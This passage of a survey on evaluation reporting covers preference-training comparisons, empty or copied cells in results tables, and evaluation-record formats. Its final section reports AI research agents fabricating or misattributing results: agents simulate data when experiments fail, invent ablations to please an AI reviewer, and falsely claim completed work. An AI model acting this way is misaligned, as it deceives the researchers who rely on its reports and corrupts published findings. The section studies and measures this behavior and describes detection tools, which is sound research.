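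Reinforcement learning worked better when it started from models without this earlier training. A method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 64.3 to 79.4, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version reached 82.9. On AIME, it raised the 2024 score from 20.7 to 28.0 but left the 2025 score almost unchanged, at 8.8 compared with 8.7.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generalizes better than reinforcement learning. Their results support a narrower claim, because the models differed in training data as well as training method. The SFT models learned from solutions written by larger models, and the reinforcement learning models did not receive those solutions at this stage.

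### Controlled comparisons of preference methods

Five studies compare preference-training methods or data selection under more uniform conditions. The oldest, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because its models are based on Llama 2. The two studies introduced here are *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) and *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025).

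| Study | Model sizes | What was equal | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 13B | Starting model and preference data | PPO ahead of DPO by 0.7 points on average |
| Spangher and colleagues | 2B | Starting model, 27 planned settings per method | DPO ahead of PPO by 10 to 11 points in win rate |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 3B to 14B | SFT stage, at least 24 settings per method | Tuned methods similar to DPO or worse |
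| Li | 0.5B to 7B | Code, learning rate and $\beta$ | No DPO variant significantly better than DPO at 1.5B |
| Oh and colleagues | 1.7B to 7B | Labels and training steps | Active selection no better than random in win rate |

Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO and PPO on five preference datasets and averaged their scores on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Treating the datasets as repeats gives an interval of about 0.05 to 1.3 points for PPO's average advantage, so the advantage is probably real but small. PPO did better at coding and worse at truthfulness. The choice of data affected scores far more, since the average score with DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

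Spangher and colleagues found the opposite order. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, DPO beat the SFT model on 69% of prompts in both summarization and dialogue, while PPO beat it on 58% and 59%. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so the gaps are only slightly larger than sampling noise would explain.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies used "DPO" to mean different things. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, while PPO learned from fresh responses. Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO that collects new preferences during training, which removes one of PPO's main advantages. Their models were also much smaller, and they measured win rates, while Ivison and colleagues mostly used benchmarks with set answers.

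Giving each method the same number of trials may also have put PPO at a disadvantage. Spangher and colleagues varied three settings per method and planned three values for each. For PPO, they varied the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature, but not the clipping range or the number of update passes. The temperatures were 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, all above the 0.7 used in the Reddit experiment. Because PPO has more settings than DPO, 27 trials cover less of what matters in PPO. The
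published description of the search is also incomplete, since the list of best configurations includes a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't among the three rates described.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method. They also improved two of the competitors, ORPO and ASFT, by giving each a separate SFT stage and a $\beta$. Both had originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage and had no $\beta$. After tuning, the claimed advantages of newer methods over DPO often disappeared. The most important factor was whether a loss compares the two responses in a pair, as DPO does, or scores each one separately, which tended to work less well. Reporting each method's best score probably inflates all the scores a little, but with similar search grids the inflation should be similar across methods.

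This study and Li's agree that new losses seldom beat DPO, but they disagree about SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues count it among the methods that compare responses within a pair and generally do well, while Li found it far behind at 1.5 billion parameters. Li's untuned $\beta$ could explain much of that gap, but not all of it, because SimPO with the same $\beta$ came first at 7 billion parameters, with 85.8% on GSM8K compared with 83.9% for DPO. That lead is only about 1.4 standard errors on 1,319 problems, before allowing for variation between training runs. A seeding fault had made Li's supervised and preference-training runs identical whatever the seed, and after fixing it Li repeated the tests only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

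Li's finding of "no significant gain" rules out very large gains but not moderate ones. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO with a $p$-value of 0.013, which would be significant in a single comparison but not after correcting for 19. With five seeds and DPO's spread of 2.3 points, a variant would have needed a lead of about six points to be significant after the correction. Five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K differed by only 0.54 on the harder MATH benchmark, so a ranking from one benchmark may not carry over to another.

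Oh and colleagues compared random selection with an active method that picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. Both methods received the same number of labels and the same training, and random selection did about as well, even with GPT-5 models as judges. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle. Random selection could have used far more labels in the same computing time, so the equal-label comparison already favors the active method. Equal labels would be the right standard if people supplied them at high cost.

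Active selection did help in one setting, Gemma-2B with the Beaver reward model. A random-selection run collapsed there, while average benchmark accuracy was almost unchanged (+0.06 ± 0.36) under active selection. Three seeds are too few to establish how much active selection reduces the risk of collapse. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a different selection rule could still beat random choice.

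## Results tables with empty, placeholder or copied cells

Researchers usually present a comparison as a table with a row for each method and a column for each benchmark. A number in the table may come from someone else's paper or be a target that nobody has reached yet, and a cell may be empty for several reasons. Readers tend to miss these differences because they treat every number as a measurement and skip over the gaps. An unpopulated table is one in which some or all cells hold no measured value, whether they are blank or filled with placeholders such as "TBD".

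### What a cell can hold

| Content | Hypothetical example | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Value measured in an identified run | 54.2, run `k7d2` | That run produced the score, and anyone with the log can check it |
| Measured value with no run given | 54.2 | The authors report this score, but outsiders can't trace it |
| Value copied from another source | 54.2, from the baseline's paper | Another team reported this score under its own settings |
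| Expected or target value | 54.2, predicted before training | The authors hoped for or predicted this score |
| Placeholder | TBD | The authors meant to add something here |
| Nothing | | Nothing, unless the authors explain the blank |

Without a note, the first four cells would all appear as 54.2.

A measured value with no run record may be accurate, but if someone reruns the evaluation and gets a different number, the reader can't tell whether the checkpoint, the settings or a typing error explains the gap. Some values are partly documented. For example, the 64.7% in Hugging Face's PPO documentation has a public training run but no evaluation run.

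A score copied from another paper can differ greatly from what the same model would score in the new paper's own evaluation. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different evaluation programs.

Metrics with the same name are sometimes calculated differently. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Some programs calculate it per token and others per word. Batzner and colleagues give both versions for two models. Llama-2-7B scores 5.5 per token and 8.8 per word, while OPT-6.7B scores 10.9 and 12.3. A table with Llama's per-word figure and OPT's per-token figure, both labeled "perplexity", would shrink the gap to 2.1.

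Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked for such disagreements in a large collection of public results. They found 181 groups of scores in which several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. The threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for sampling noise, so some of these differences could be due to chance, especially on small test sets. Even so, a copied score needs its source beside it.

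Target values, such as the loss that the Marin team forecast before training, belong in a plan. In a results table, a target would look like a measurement, and a program that collects scores from papers could store it as one.

### What a blank may mean

| Reason for the blank | Example | What a reader may infer once the authors give the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not run | The judge model was too expensive | Nothing about the score |
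| Failed | The policy collapsed, or the evaluation server crashed | A collapse counts against the method, while a server crash does not |
| Not applicable | Reward-model accuracy for a model trained only with SFT | No score could exist |
| Withheld | Publishing the result could help people misuse the model | A score may exist, but outsiders can't see it |
| Unfinished | The evaluation was still running at the deadline | A later version may contain the score |

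A collapsed training run seldom justifies a blank cell, because it usually leaves a checkpoint that the team can still evaluate. Huang and colleagues evaluated their two collapsed PPO models and reported the results. If they had written "failed" instead, readers would not have known how bad the summaries were.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to withhold sensitive details if sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the evaluation. If private test prompts became public, for example, developers could train on them. Writing "withheld" in the cell tells readers that the gap is deliberate, normally without revealing any sensitive details.

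A short legend is often enough to explain empty or placeholder cells. Reuel and colleagues compare their system with fifteen other reporting tools in a table with many blank cells, and they note below it that a blank means "out of scope". Batzner and colleagues use "N/A" in a comparison of official benchmark results with their own reruns. They explain in the caption that the two evaluations had no test examples in common, so they couldn't calculate how often the scores agreed. Without the caption, readers would probably assume that the benchmark didn't apply to those models.

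Blank fields are ambiguous in large databases too. *Every Eval Ever* is a format for evaluation results and a public database that held about 230,000 of them by May 2026. The field for the online service that ran the model is empty for 80.6% of results and contains "unknown" for another 18.4%. "Unknown" is slightly more informative because it rules out "not applicable". Some of the empty fields are probably correct, since contributors who run a model on their own hardware are supposed to fill in a different field, but the totals don't show how many.

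The worst way to record a missing score is as a zero. When the database's converter for lm-eval-harness, a popular evaluation program, finds no numeric score for an answer to a test question, it records 0.0 and marks the answer wrong. If a model answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly and a fault deletes the scores of 50 questions at random, the accuracy recalculated from the converted records would be about 57%. Recording a zero is an odd choice, because the project's rule for unknown settings is to leave the field out rather than fill in a default.

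A zero can also come from a fault in generation. When Batzner and colleagues reran one reasoning benchmark on Pythia models, they found that the official answers were empty and had scored zero. Their own runs produced answers that scored low but above zero. They could identify the cause of the zeros only because the individual answers were still available.

### How missing cells distort an average

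In the following invented example, developers have scores for a new method on five benchmarks but report only the first three. The baseline's row is complete.

| Benchmark | New method, true score | New method, as printed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 68 |
| 2 | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| 3 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| 4 | 41 | (blank) | 50 |
| 5 | 36 | (blank) | 47 |
| Average | 55 | 66 | 58 |

The new method appears to be eight points ahead of the baseline, when it is really three points behind. If $m$ of $k$ scores are missing, the error in the average is

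$$\bar{s}_{\text{printed}} - \bar{s}_{\text{all}} = \frac{m}{k}\left(\bar{s}_{\text{printed}} - \bar{s}_{\text{missing}}\right)$$

The error here is $\frac{2}{5}(66 - 38.5) = 11$ points. It grows with the share of missing cells and with the gap between the printed and missing scores.

The average would be just as wrong even if the developers hid nothing. Benchmarks 4 and 5 are the hardest, and perhaps their long answers ran into a time limit. If two cells went missing at random, the printed average could be anywhere from 46.3 to 66, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points around the true 55. Random gaps don't favor the method on average, but they can easily reverse a three-point difference in a single table. Filling the blanks for benchmarks 4 and 5 with zeros would give 39.6, which is further from 55 than the 66 that results from leaving them out.

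Readers can recalculate the baseline's average over the same three benchmarks, which gives 64.3. The new method's lead then shrinks to 1.7 points. That comparison is fair, but it covers only those three benchmarks.

Readers can also work out what the missing scores would have to be. To match the baseline over all five benchmarks, the new method would need to average 46 on the last two. It actually averaged 38.5, although a reader might reasonably have guessed more than 46, because the baseline averaged 48.5 on those two and the new method was one or two points ahead on each of the others. Estimating missing scores from the visible ones fails when the scores are missing because they are low. Without any assumption about the missing scores, the reader knows only that the full average lies between 39.6 and 79.6, which doesn't settle which method is better.

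Authors can create the same bias without leaving a gap. If they delete the last two columns for both methods, the table looks complete and the new method scores better in every remaining column.

### Empty tables in a plan

A table drawn up before the experiment makes this kind of deletion visible. Statisticians planning a clinical trial routinely put table shells in the statistical analysis plan before the data exist. These shells have titles, row and column labels and footnotes but no results. They commit the team to particular outcomes and summaries, and programmers can use them to write the analysis code in advance.

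The shell for a DPO experiment could have rows for the SFT model, DPO and the new method, and columns for two win rates, a safety benchmark and average response length. Its footnotes would give the number of training seeds, the judge version and the planned test. The team could include the shell in the experiment's registration, dated and marked "planned, no results yet". If the table in the final paper had no safety column, anyone could compare it with the shell and ask why.

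Public evaluation data rarely includes links to preregistrations. The *Evaluation Cards* system has a field for such a link, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection. Plans may still have existed for some of them, because much of the collection comes from existing leaderboards, whose operators had no reason to supply a link.

An empty table becomes a fault when someone publishes it as a report, or when the text around it claims results that the table doesn't contain. If a model's page describes it as "better than DPO on all benchmarks" above a grid of TBDs, the sentence is an unsupported claim. The same sentence above a table with three of five columns filled is less obviously wrong, but it still claims more than the authors have shown. (A made-up number in place of the TBD would be worse, because readers could no longer see that the measurement was missing.)

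A "TBD" from last week may mean an evaluation is still running. If the file's history shows that nobody has edited the table for two years, it is safer to assume the evaluation never finished.

### How many models come with results

Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, encourages developers to describe each model on a page called a model card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analyzed the 32,111 cards on the site as of October 1, 2022. While 74.3% had a section on training, only 15.4% had one on evaluation. Of those evaluation sections, 26.9% contained results, which is about 4% of all cards.

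That is roughly 1,330 models. Most of the 74,970 models on the site had no card, so fewer than 2% of all models had results in an evaluation section. (The paper gives the share of models with cards as 44.2%, but its counts work out to 42.8%.) Evaluation sections were more common for popular models, appearing on 47 of the 100 top cards. These figures are approximate because Liang and colleagues found sections by searching for keywords and then sorted the sentences by topic. Some developers had also published results in a paper but not on the card.

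The data predate DPO, so they describe earlier habits. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) used newer data, collected in June 2024, and found evaluation documentation for about 15.9% of projects that were ready to use. The earlier percentage is close but is a share of all cards, so the similarity doesn't show that habits stayed the same.

Chakraborti and colleagues also studied 789 projects on a popular leaderboard and found that models with higher scores were less likely to have their risks documented. This finding is about written warnings rather than missing scores, but it shows that gaps in documentation can depend on how well a model performs, so readers shouldn't assume the gaps are random.

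More recent counts check which details accompany published results, so they can't show how many models have no results. In 2026, Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. The sampling temperature was missing from 93.9% and the limit on output length from 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the developers' results included none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' results included 16.6% of them on average.

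The same project's live page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, gives a lower figure of 78%, based on 134,652 combinations. The difference may reflect better reporting, the page's much larger collection, or a different definition of the required settings.

These figures don't separate preference-tuned models from the rest or include a count of placeholder tables. A keyword search like the one used for the 2022 cards could count a heading followed by "coming soon" as an evaluation section.

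### Result records attached to models

Two projects launched in February 2026 store each score as a separate record instead of as text in a table. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes one of them, which collects scores from model pages and displays them on a leaderboard for each benchmark. It keeps the scores in small files under version control, so readers can see when a score changes.

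InfoQ also calls the submissions reproducible, which is too generous. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a record needs only three things: the benchmark, the task and the value. This is a complete record from that page, for a benchmark of difficult science questions:

```yaml
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
    task_id: gpqa_diamond
  value: 0.412
```

The 0.412 in the example is a measured value with no run recorded for it. Developers can add the benchmark's exact version, the date, notes on the setup and a link to the evaluation logs, but all of these are optional. If they leave out the date, the site uses the date they saved the file, which could be months after the evaluation. The scale can also be unclear, since 0.412 is presumably a fraction while the other example on the page, 20.90, is presumably a percentage.

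Badges show readers some of what lies behind a score:

| Badge | When it appears | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A valid token shows that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own service | The run took place, though its settings may still be poor |
| Community | Someone has proposed the score, and the model's owner has not yet accepted it | The owner may not have checked it |
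| Source | The record links to logs or another source | Readers can investigate further |

The *Every Eval Ever* database also has a "verified" checkmark, but there it means that an organization submitted the data through its own Hugging Face account. A reader who confused the two marks could mistake a developer's own claim for a checked run.

EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* mentions that owners can reject proposed scores or hide results on their models' pages. This protects them from spam and mistakes. It also lets them remove accurate but unflattering scores, so the missing-cell bias can affect leaderboards as well as papers.

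*Every Eval Ever* records are much more detailed. Each has a unique identifier and can include the evaluator, the settings, the metric's range, whether higher scores are better, and every answer the model gave. One field shows whether the contributor measured the score or copied it from a paper or leaderboard, and another shows whether the evaluator developed the model. If two sources report different scores, as with LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both.

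Contributors never edit an accepted record. To correct one, they add a new record and mark the old one as superseded. A retracted record stays in place with a short reason for the retraction. Authors could do the same with a published table, since other papers may already have copied the old number.

For preference training, the database can import AlpacaEval's ordinary and length-corrected win rates along with the average response length. It can also store the judge model and its prompt if the evaluation log contains them. It only partly supports human preference ratings.

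A conversion tool now turns these detailed records into Hugging Face's short ones and adds a link to the full version. Before submitting, it checks whether the model's page already has a score for the same task. If the existing score is different, the tool labels the new one `score_conflict` and leaves the decision to the contributor. It handles only four benchmarks so far, all testing knowledge or reasoning, so contributors still have to enter a DPO win rate manually.

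### A convention for filling a table

Both projects accept incomplete records, and for old results they have little choice, because much of the missing information is probably lost. Authors filling in their own table are in a better position, since they know why each cell is blank. They can give every cell a status code:

| Code | Status | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| M | Measured | Value, run identifiers and number of seeds |
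| C | Copied | Value and exact source, including its version |
| N | Not run | Reason |
| F | Failed | Run identifiers and what went wrong |
| X | Not applicable | Reason |
| W | Withheld | Reason, and who holds the result |
| U | Unfinished | Run identifiers and expected date |

Targets and placeholders have no code because they don't belong in a results table. The full information can go in a separate file with one row per cell. These entries are invented:

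| Method and benchmark | Value | Status | Runs | Training seeds | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1 | 68 | M | `d11` to `d15` | 5 | 2026-09-14 | Team's evaluation log |
| DPO, 4 | 50 | C | Not given | 1 | 2026-03-02 | DPO model's paper, version 2 |
| New method, 1 | 70 | M | `n11` to `n15` | 5 | 2026-09-15 | Team's evaluation log |
| New method, 4 | None | F | `n41` to `n45` | 5 | 2026-09-16 | Error log: judge unavailable |
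| New method, 5 | None | N | None | 0 | 2026-09-20 | Team's note: no budget left |

The run identifiers here belong to evaluation runs. The date is the day of the evaluation or, for a copied value, the day its source was published. For a benchmark the team never ran, the date is the day they decided not to run it. If only three of five planned seeds finished, the entry should read "3 of 5", because "3" alone would suggest that only three were planned.

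The printed table needs only the values, their uncertainties, a letter for every cell that isn't a fresh measurement, and a one-line legend. A script should build the table from the file and stop if any cell has no status. It should average only over benchmarks for which every method has a score, print the number of those benchmarks, and store missing values as missing, never as zero.

Automation matters because people tend to leave optional fields empty. Of the 639 model cards in the 2022 data that covered environmental impact, 542 contained standard text from two model-building tools, so few people had written the section by hand. Similarly, the run identifier, date and number of seeds are more likely to be recorded if the evaluation program writes them into the file than if authors have only a guideline to follow.

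A status code is still an unverified claim. The developers in the invented example could write "not run" for the two benchmarks on which their method did badly. Readers could catch this more easily if the team's tracker were public and listed an evaluation run for each benchmark.

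## Numbers without a matching run in papers written by AI agents

Results tables may now be filled in by an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code, read the output and draft the paper. An agent can put a plausible number in every cell and leave no sign that an experiment failed. Some of these numbers are fabricated, meaning that no run produced them. Others are misattributed, meaning that a run produced them but the paper reports them for a different experiment, metric or run. Both look like ordinary measurements to a reader who has only the finished paper.

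### From a failed run to a finished table

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collects 201 research tasks from workshops at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. For each task, an agent proposes an idea, plans and runs the experiments, and writes a paper, which two language models grade. To keep the experiments manageable, the team tested the experimental stage on only ten hand-picked tasks, most of them about trustworthy AI. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten tasks, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data.

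The execution logs show that when the experiment crashed or depended on software the agent couldn't get to work, the agent wrote code to generate simulated results instead of stopping or reporting the failure. The writing stage needs only a set of results, so it continued as if the experiment had worked. Agents fabricated results even when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to favor output that looks complete, but they didn't test this explanation.

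The paper's widely repeated figure of 80% comes from these eight tasks out of ten. Even if the ten tasks were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 49% to 94%. The model is also several generations old, so the figure is evidence that the problem was common in early 2025, but it is not an estimate for current agents.

Human reviewers caught some of the fabricated results because the values were implausible. One reviewer noticed that the paper reported 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. The grading models, which could also inspect the code, found more cases. A made-up DPO win rate of 54% would look plausible to a reader, since many real experiments get similar results.

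### Ablations invented for a reviewer

Fabrication can also start after the experiments have succeeded. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. A coding agent edits the program until it beats the baseline, then prepares ablations, which are tests with one component removed or one setting changed. A writing agent drafts the paper from summaries of the results and revises it after comments from an AI reviewer.

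When the reviewer complained that the ablations were insufficient, the writing agent often added ablations that had never been run. The review score then went up because the reviewer could see only the text, not the result files.

To prevent this, the developers told the writing agent not to invent data if a reviewer asked for a new experiment, and gave it detailed, structured summaries of the real results. The summaries were particularly important because the agent tended to ignore the instruction when it had too little real information. A program that converted the ablation results directly into tables also greatly reduced copying errors.

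Two of the three papers the team selected for release described auxiliary experiments that nobody had run. These were in the ablations and analysis, so a reader who checks only the main comparison would miss them. For one baseline, the team passed over two papers with higher AI review scores than the one it chose, because those two contained more false numbers and claims. Selecting papers by review score alone would therefore have made the problem worse.

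### 135 papers on fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. The researchers asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to fifteen of the scientists' own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents attempted all fifteen follow-ups, with no time limit and up to five rounds of revision. The researchers instructed the agents in advance that every number in the paper had to trace to a log entry.

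GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then graded each of the 135 submissions four times. The first part of the grading was an integrity check, which a submission passed only if it passed every item. Only 21 submissions did:

| Agent | Submissions passing, out of 15 | Average share of integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
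| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

Because of the all-or-nothing rule, the pass rate looks worse than the results on individual items. Submissions had about 18 items each, so an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each item would pass the whole check only about 40% of the time. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed, but none from the six agents at the bottom.

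The judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90 of the 114 failed submissions, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, false claims of completed work in 68, and hard-coded results presented as computed ones in only two. A submission could have several faults.

Some of the false claims probably came from weak checks. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. The agent then checked for completeness against the script's list of runs, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing. Comparing the runs with the original plan would have revealed the missing ones.

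The best-scoring agent and the judge were the same model, GPT-6 Astra, so the judge may have been too easy on its own work. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of the scientists, and the two agreed on all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. But the scientists read only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison can't show whether the judge favored its own papers.

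### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalyzed all 540 of these judgments. Many of the faults were discrepancies in detail. One paper claimed 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds when only nine had run.

The team then labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, comparing each with the agent's files. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

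| Label | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | A result file gives this value for the quantity described |
| Wrong source | 47 | The value appears only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic |
| Not found | 6 | No available file supports the value |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were somewhere in the agent's files. After correcting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate the share at 81%. They conclude that misattribution is a major failure in this benchmark and that numbers missing from the files are less common. The six missing values aren't necessarily fabricated, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or quoted it from an earlier paper.

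The errors followed a few patterns, and each has a close equivalent in preference training. The last column here is hypothetical:

| What the paper reported | What the value was | Equivalent in a DPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run | The spread between seeds printed as the gain over the baseline |
| Accuracy of the proposed method | The baseline's accuracy | The baseline's win rate in the new method's row |
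| Mean over three seeds | One seed's result | The best seed's win rate labeled as an average |
| Error under one condition | The error under another condition | The win rate at $\beta = 0.1$ reported for $\beta = 0.05$ |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds | A judge's grade that matches only a timer |

An obvious automated test is to search the agent's files for each reported value. This test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because result files contain so many values that almost any number will match one of them. To measure this, the team changed each number by seven units in its last decimal place, such as from 0.4583 to 0.4590. About 88% of the changed numbers also appeared somewhere in the files.

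That 88% also weakens the four-in-five finding. A plausible number invented by an agent would probably match something in the files by chance, and the annotators would then label it "wrong source". Even if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 might be expected to match, which is the number that did. The cost multiplier of 1.57 could easily be a coincidence. A baseline accuracy of 0.9992 in the proposed method's row is much better evidence of misattribution, because the metric is the same and only the method is wrong. The study establishes that misattribution happens, but the proportion remains uncertain. Counting only the matches from a closely related run or metric would give a firmer estimate.

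### Checking the context and testing decoys

The same team built a program that tries to establish whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses no language model and works in these steps:

1. **Extract the numbers.** The program reads the paper's LaTeX source and collects every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It saves the words around each number, or the row label, column header and caption for a number in a table.
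2. **Index the results.** It collects every number in the agent's result files and logs, with the name of the file and field that contain it. It ignores the agent's own prose and code, because a number written there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. **Match the values.** It finds all entries that round to the reported number, and sets aside those in large dumps of raw data. A reported 8.04% can match 0.0804.
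4. **Compare the context.** It scores each match by how many words the paper's description shares with the entry's file and field names.
5. **Test the decoys.** It repeats the search with ten nearby wrong values, made by moving the last digit up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. The real number has to score higher than every decoy.
6. **Give a verdict.** It certifies the number if the context score is at least 0.12 and the number beats all ten decoys. Otherwise, it reports that it couldn't identify the source or couldn't find the value.

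If $C$ is the set of words describing the number in the paper and $E$ is the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The numerator counts the shared words, and the denominator keeps long lists of generic words from scoring well. One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the program found 0.87487 in a field called `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy's score, and the program certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the number. The annotators agreed with both decisions.

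The method would behave differently on a set of similar training runs. Suppose a paper states that DPO's mean win rate was 54.2%, so that $C$ contains "DPO", "mean", "win" and "rate". The agent saved each seed's result in a field such as `dpo/seed2/win_rate`:

| What the files contain | Score for 54.2 | Best decoy score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 at 54.18, with no similar results nearby | 0.67 | 0 | Certified, although it is only one seed |
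| Seed 2 at 54.18 and seed 3 at 54.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Not certified |
| The same two results and a saved mean of 54.20 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Certified correctly |

In the top row, one seed's result is mistaken for the mean because three of the four words match. In the middle row, a decoy of 54.4 matches seed 3 equally well, which prevents this mistake. The bottom row shows the benefit of saving the mean in its own field, `dpo/mean/win_rate`, instead of calculating it while writing the paper.

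### Why an uncertified number may still be correct

The program certified 85 of the 211 labeled results, and the annotators had found 78 of those 85 traceable (92%, 95% interval 84% to 97%). On submissions the team had held out for a final test, 27 of the 29 certified results were traceable.

But 80 of the 126 results that the program did not certify were also traceable, so treating every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right. The program missed some traceable results because their sentences contained so many numbers that the descriptions overlapped too little with any one field name, and others because a log line or a vaguely named field scored higher than the correct entry. After correcting for the sampling, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the program certifies about 23% of reported results, so most of a paper's results would still need another kind of check.

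The context score and the decoys protect against different errors. With the context score alone, the program would have certified 95 traceable numbers out of 103, which is as precise as using both and covers more of the paper. But it would also have certified 18.9% of the deliberately wrong values, compared with 1.3% using both. The decoys therefore matter most if an agent invents numbers.

The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the annotators saw. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. In the part of the sample not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable. A team could use the program to certify what it can and a language model to decide which of the remaining numbers a person should check first.

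The labels are reasonably good but not independent, because both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 results they both examined, after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabeled 20 earlier results without seeing the original labels, 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source".

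The team also ran the program on 99 submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% of those from each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because in the labeled sample the program certified about half of the traceable numbers both from GPT-5.6 Sol and from the other agents.

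That argument fails because the team deliberately filled about 40% of the sample with certified numbers, whichever agent wrote the paper, which pushes the two rates together. The wider results imply a real difference. If 92% of the certified numbers from GPT-5.6 Sol are correct, the program must have recognized at least 58% of that agent's traceable numbers, well above the program's overall rate of about 35%. The OpenAI agents' files may be easier for the program to match, perhaps because their field names are clearer, so its scores are a poor way to rank agents.

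### A second judge with a different pass rate

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions under the official instructions. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, seven passed only with Claude Opus 5.5 and one passed only with GPT-6 Astra.

| Developer of the agent | Items failed by GPT-6 Astra | Items failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
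|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put the three groups in the same order, which is fairly good evidence that GPT-6 Astra didn't create OpenAI's lead by favoring its own work. The absolute pass rate is much less reliable. Compared with the official judge, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the OpenAI submissions had few failures that a more lenient judge could overturn. Human experts didn't settle the disputed items, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. The judges ran in different software with different access to files, which could explain part of the gap between them.

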